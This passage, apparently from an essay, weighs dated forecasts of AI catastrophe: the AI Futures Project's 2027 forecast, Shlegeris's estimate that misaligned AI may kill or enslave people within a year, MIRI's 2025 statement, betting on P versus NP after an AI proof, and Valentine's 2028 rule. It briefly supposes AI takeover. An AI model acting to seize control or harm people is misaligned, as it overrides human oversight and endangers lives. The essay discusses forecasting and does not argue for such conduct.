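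Other people have given dates. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the AI Futures Project's forecast that, on the current path, an AI able to match the staff of an AI lab will arrive in 2027. That forecast can be tested whether or not a catastrophe happens. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Shlegeris thought a year without such disruption was more likely, so one would count only slightly against his estimate. Almost nothing that happens by 2027 could contradict MIRI's statement of August 2025, which said it was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

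The next famous problem on the list is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the Riemann proof, betting markets moved from 5% to over 50% on a resolution before 2028, which he calls an overreaction. Anyone who wants to make this the new warning sign should say which answer they mean. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, and a proof of that would be alarming only for what it revealed about the AI that found it. A practical method showing that the answer is yes would be dangerous in itself, because anyone could use it to solve a huge range of problems, including breaking most codes.

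In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed a date for pessimists to reconsider, which is rare. If the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025, with disaster always seeming imminent, Valentine thinks they should stop and seriously question their focus on doom. Valentine could not define "basically" precisely and asked readers for help. AI has already changed so much since June 2025 that the condition looks unlikely to hold. Valentine's rule does not cover the case where 2028 brings far stronger AI and still no catastrophe, which is when people who adopted it would most need guidance.
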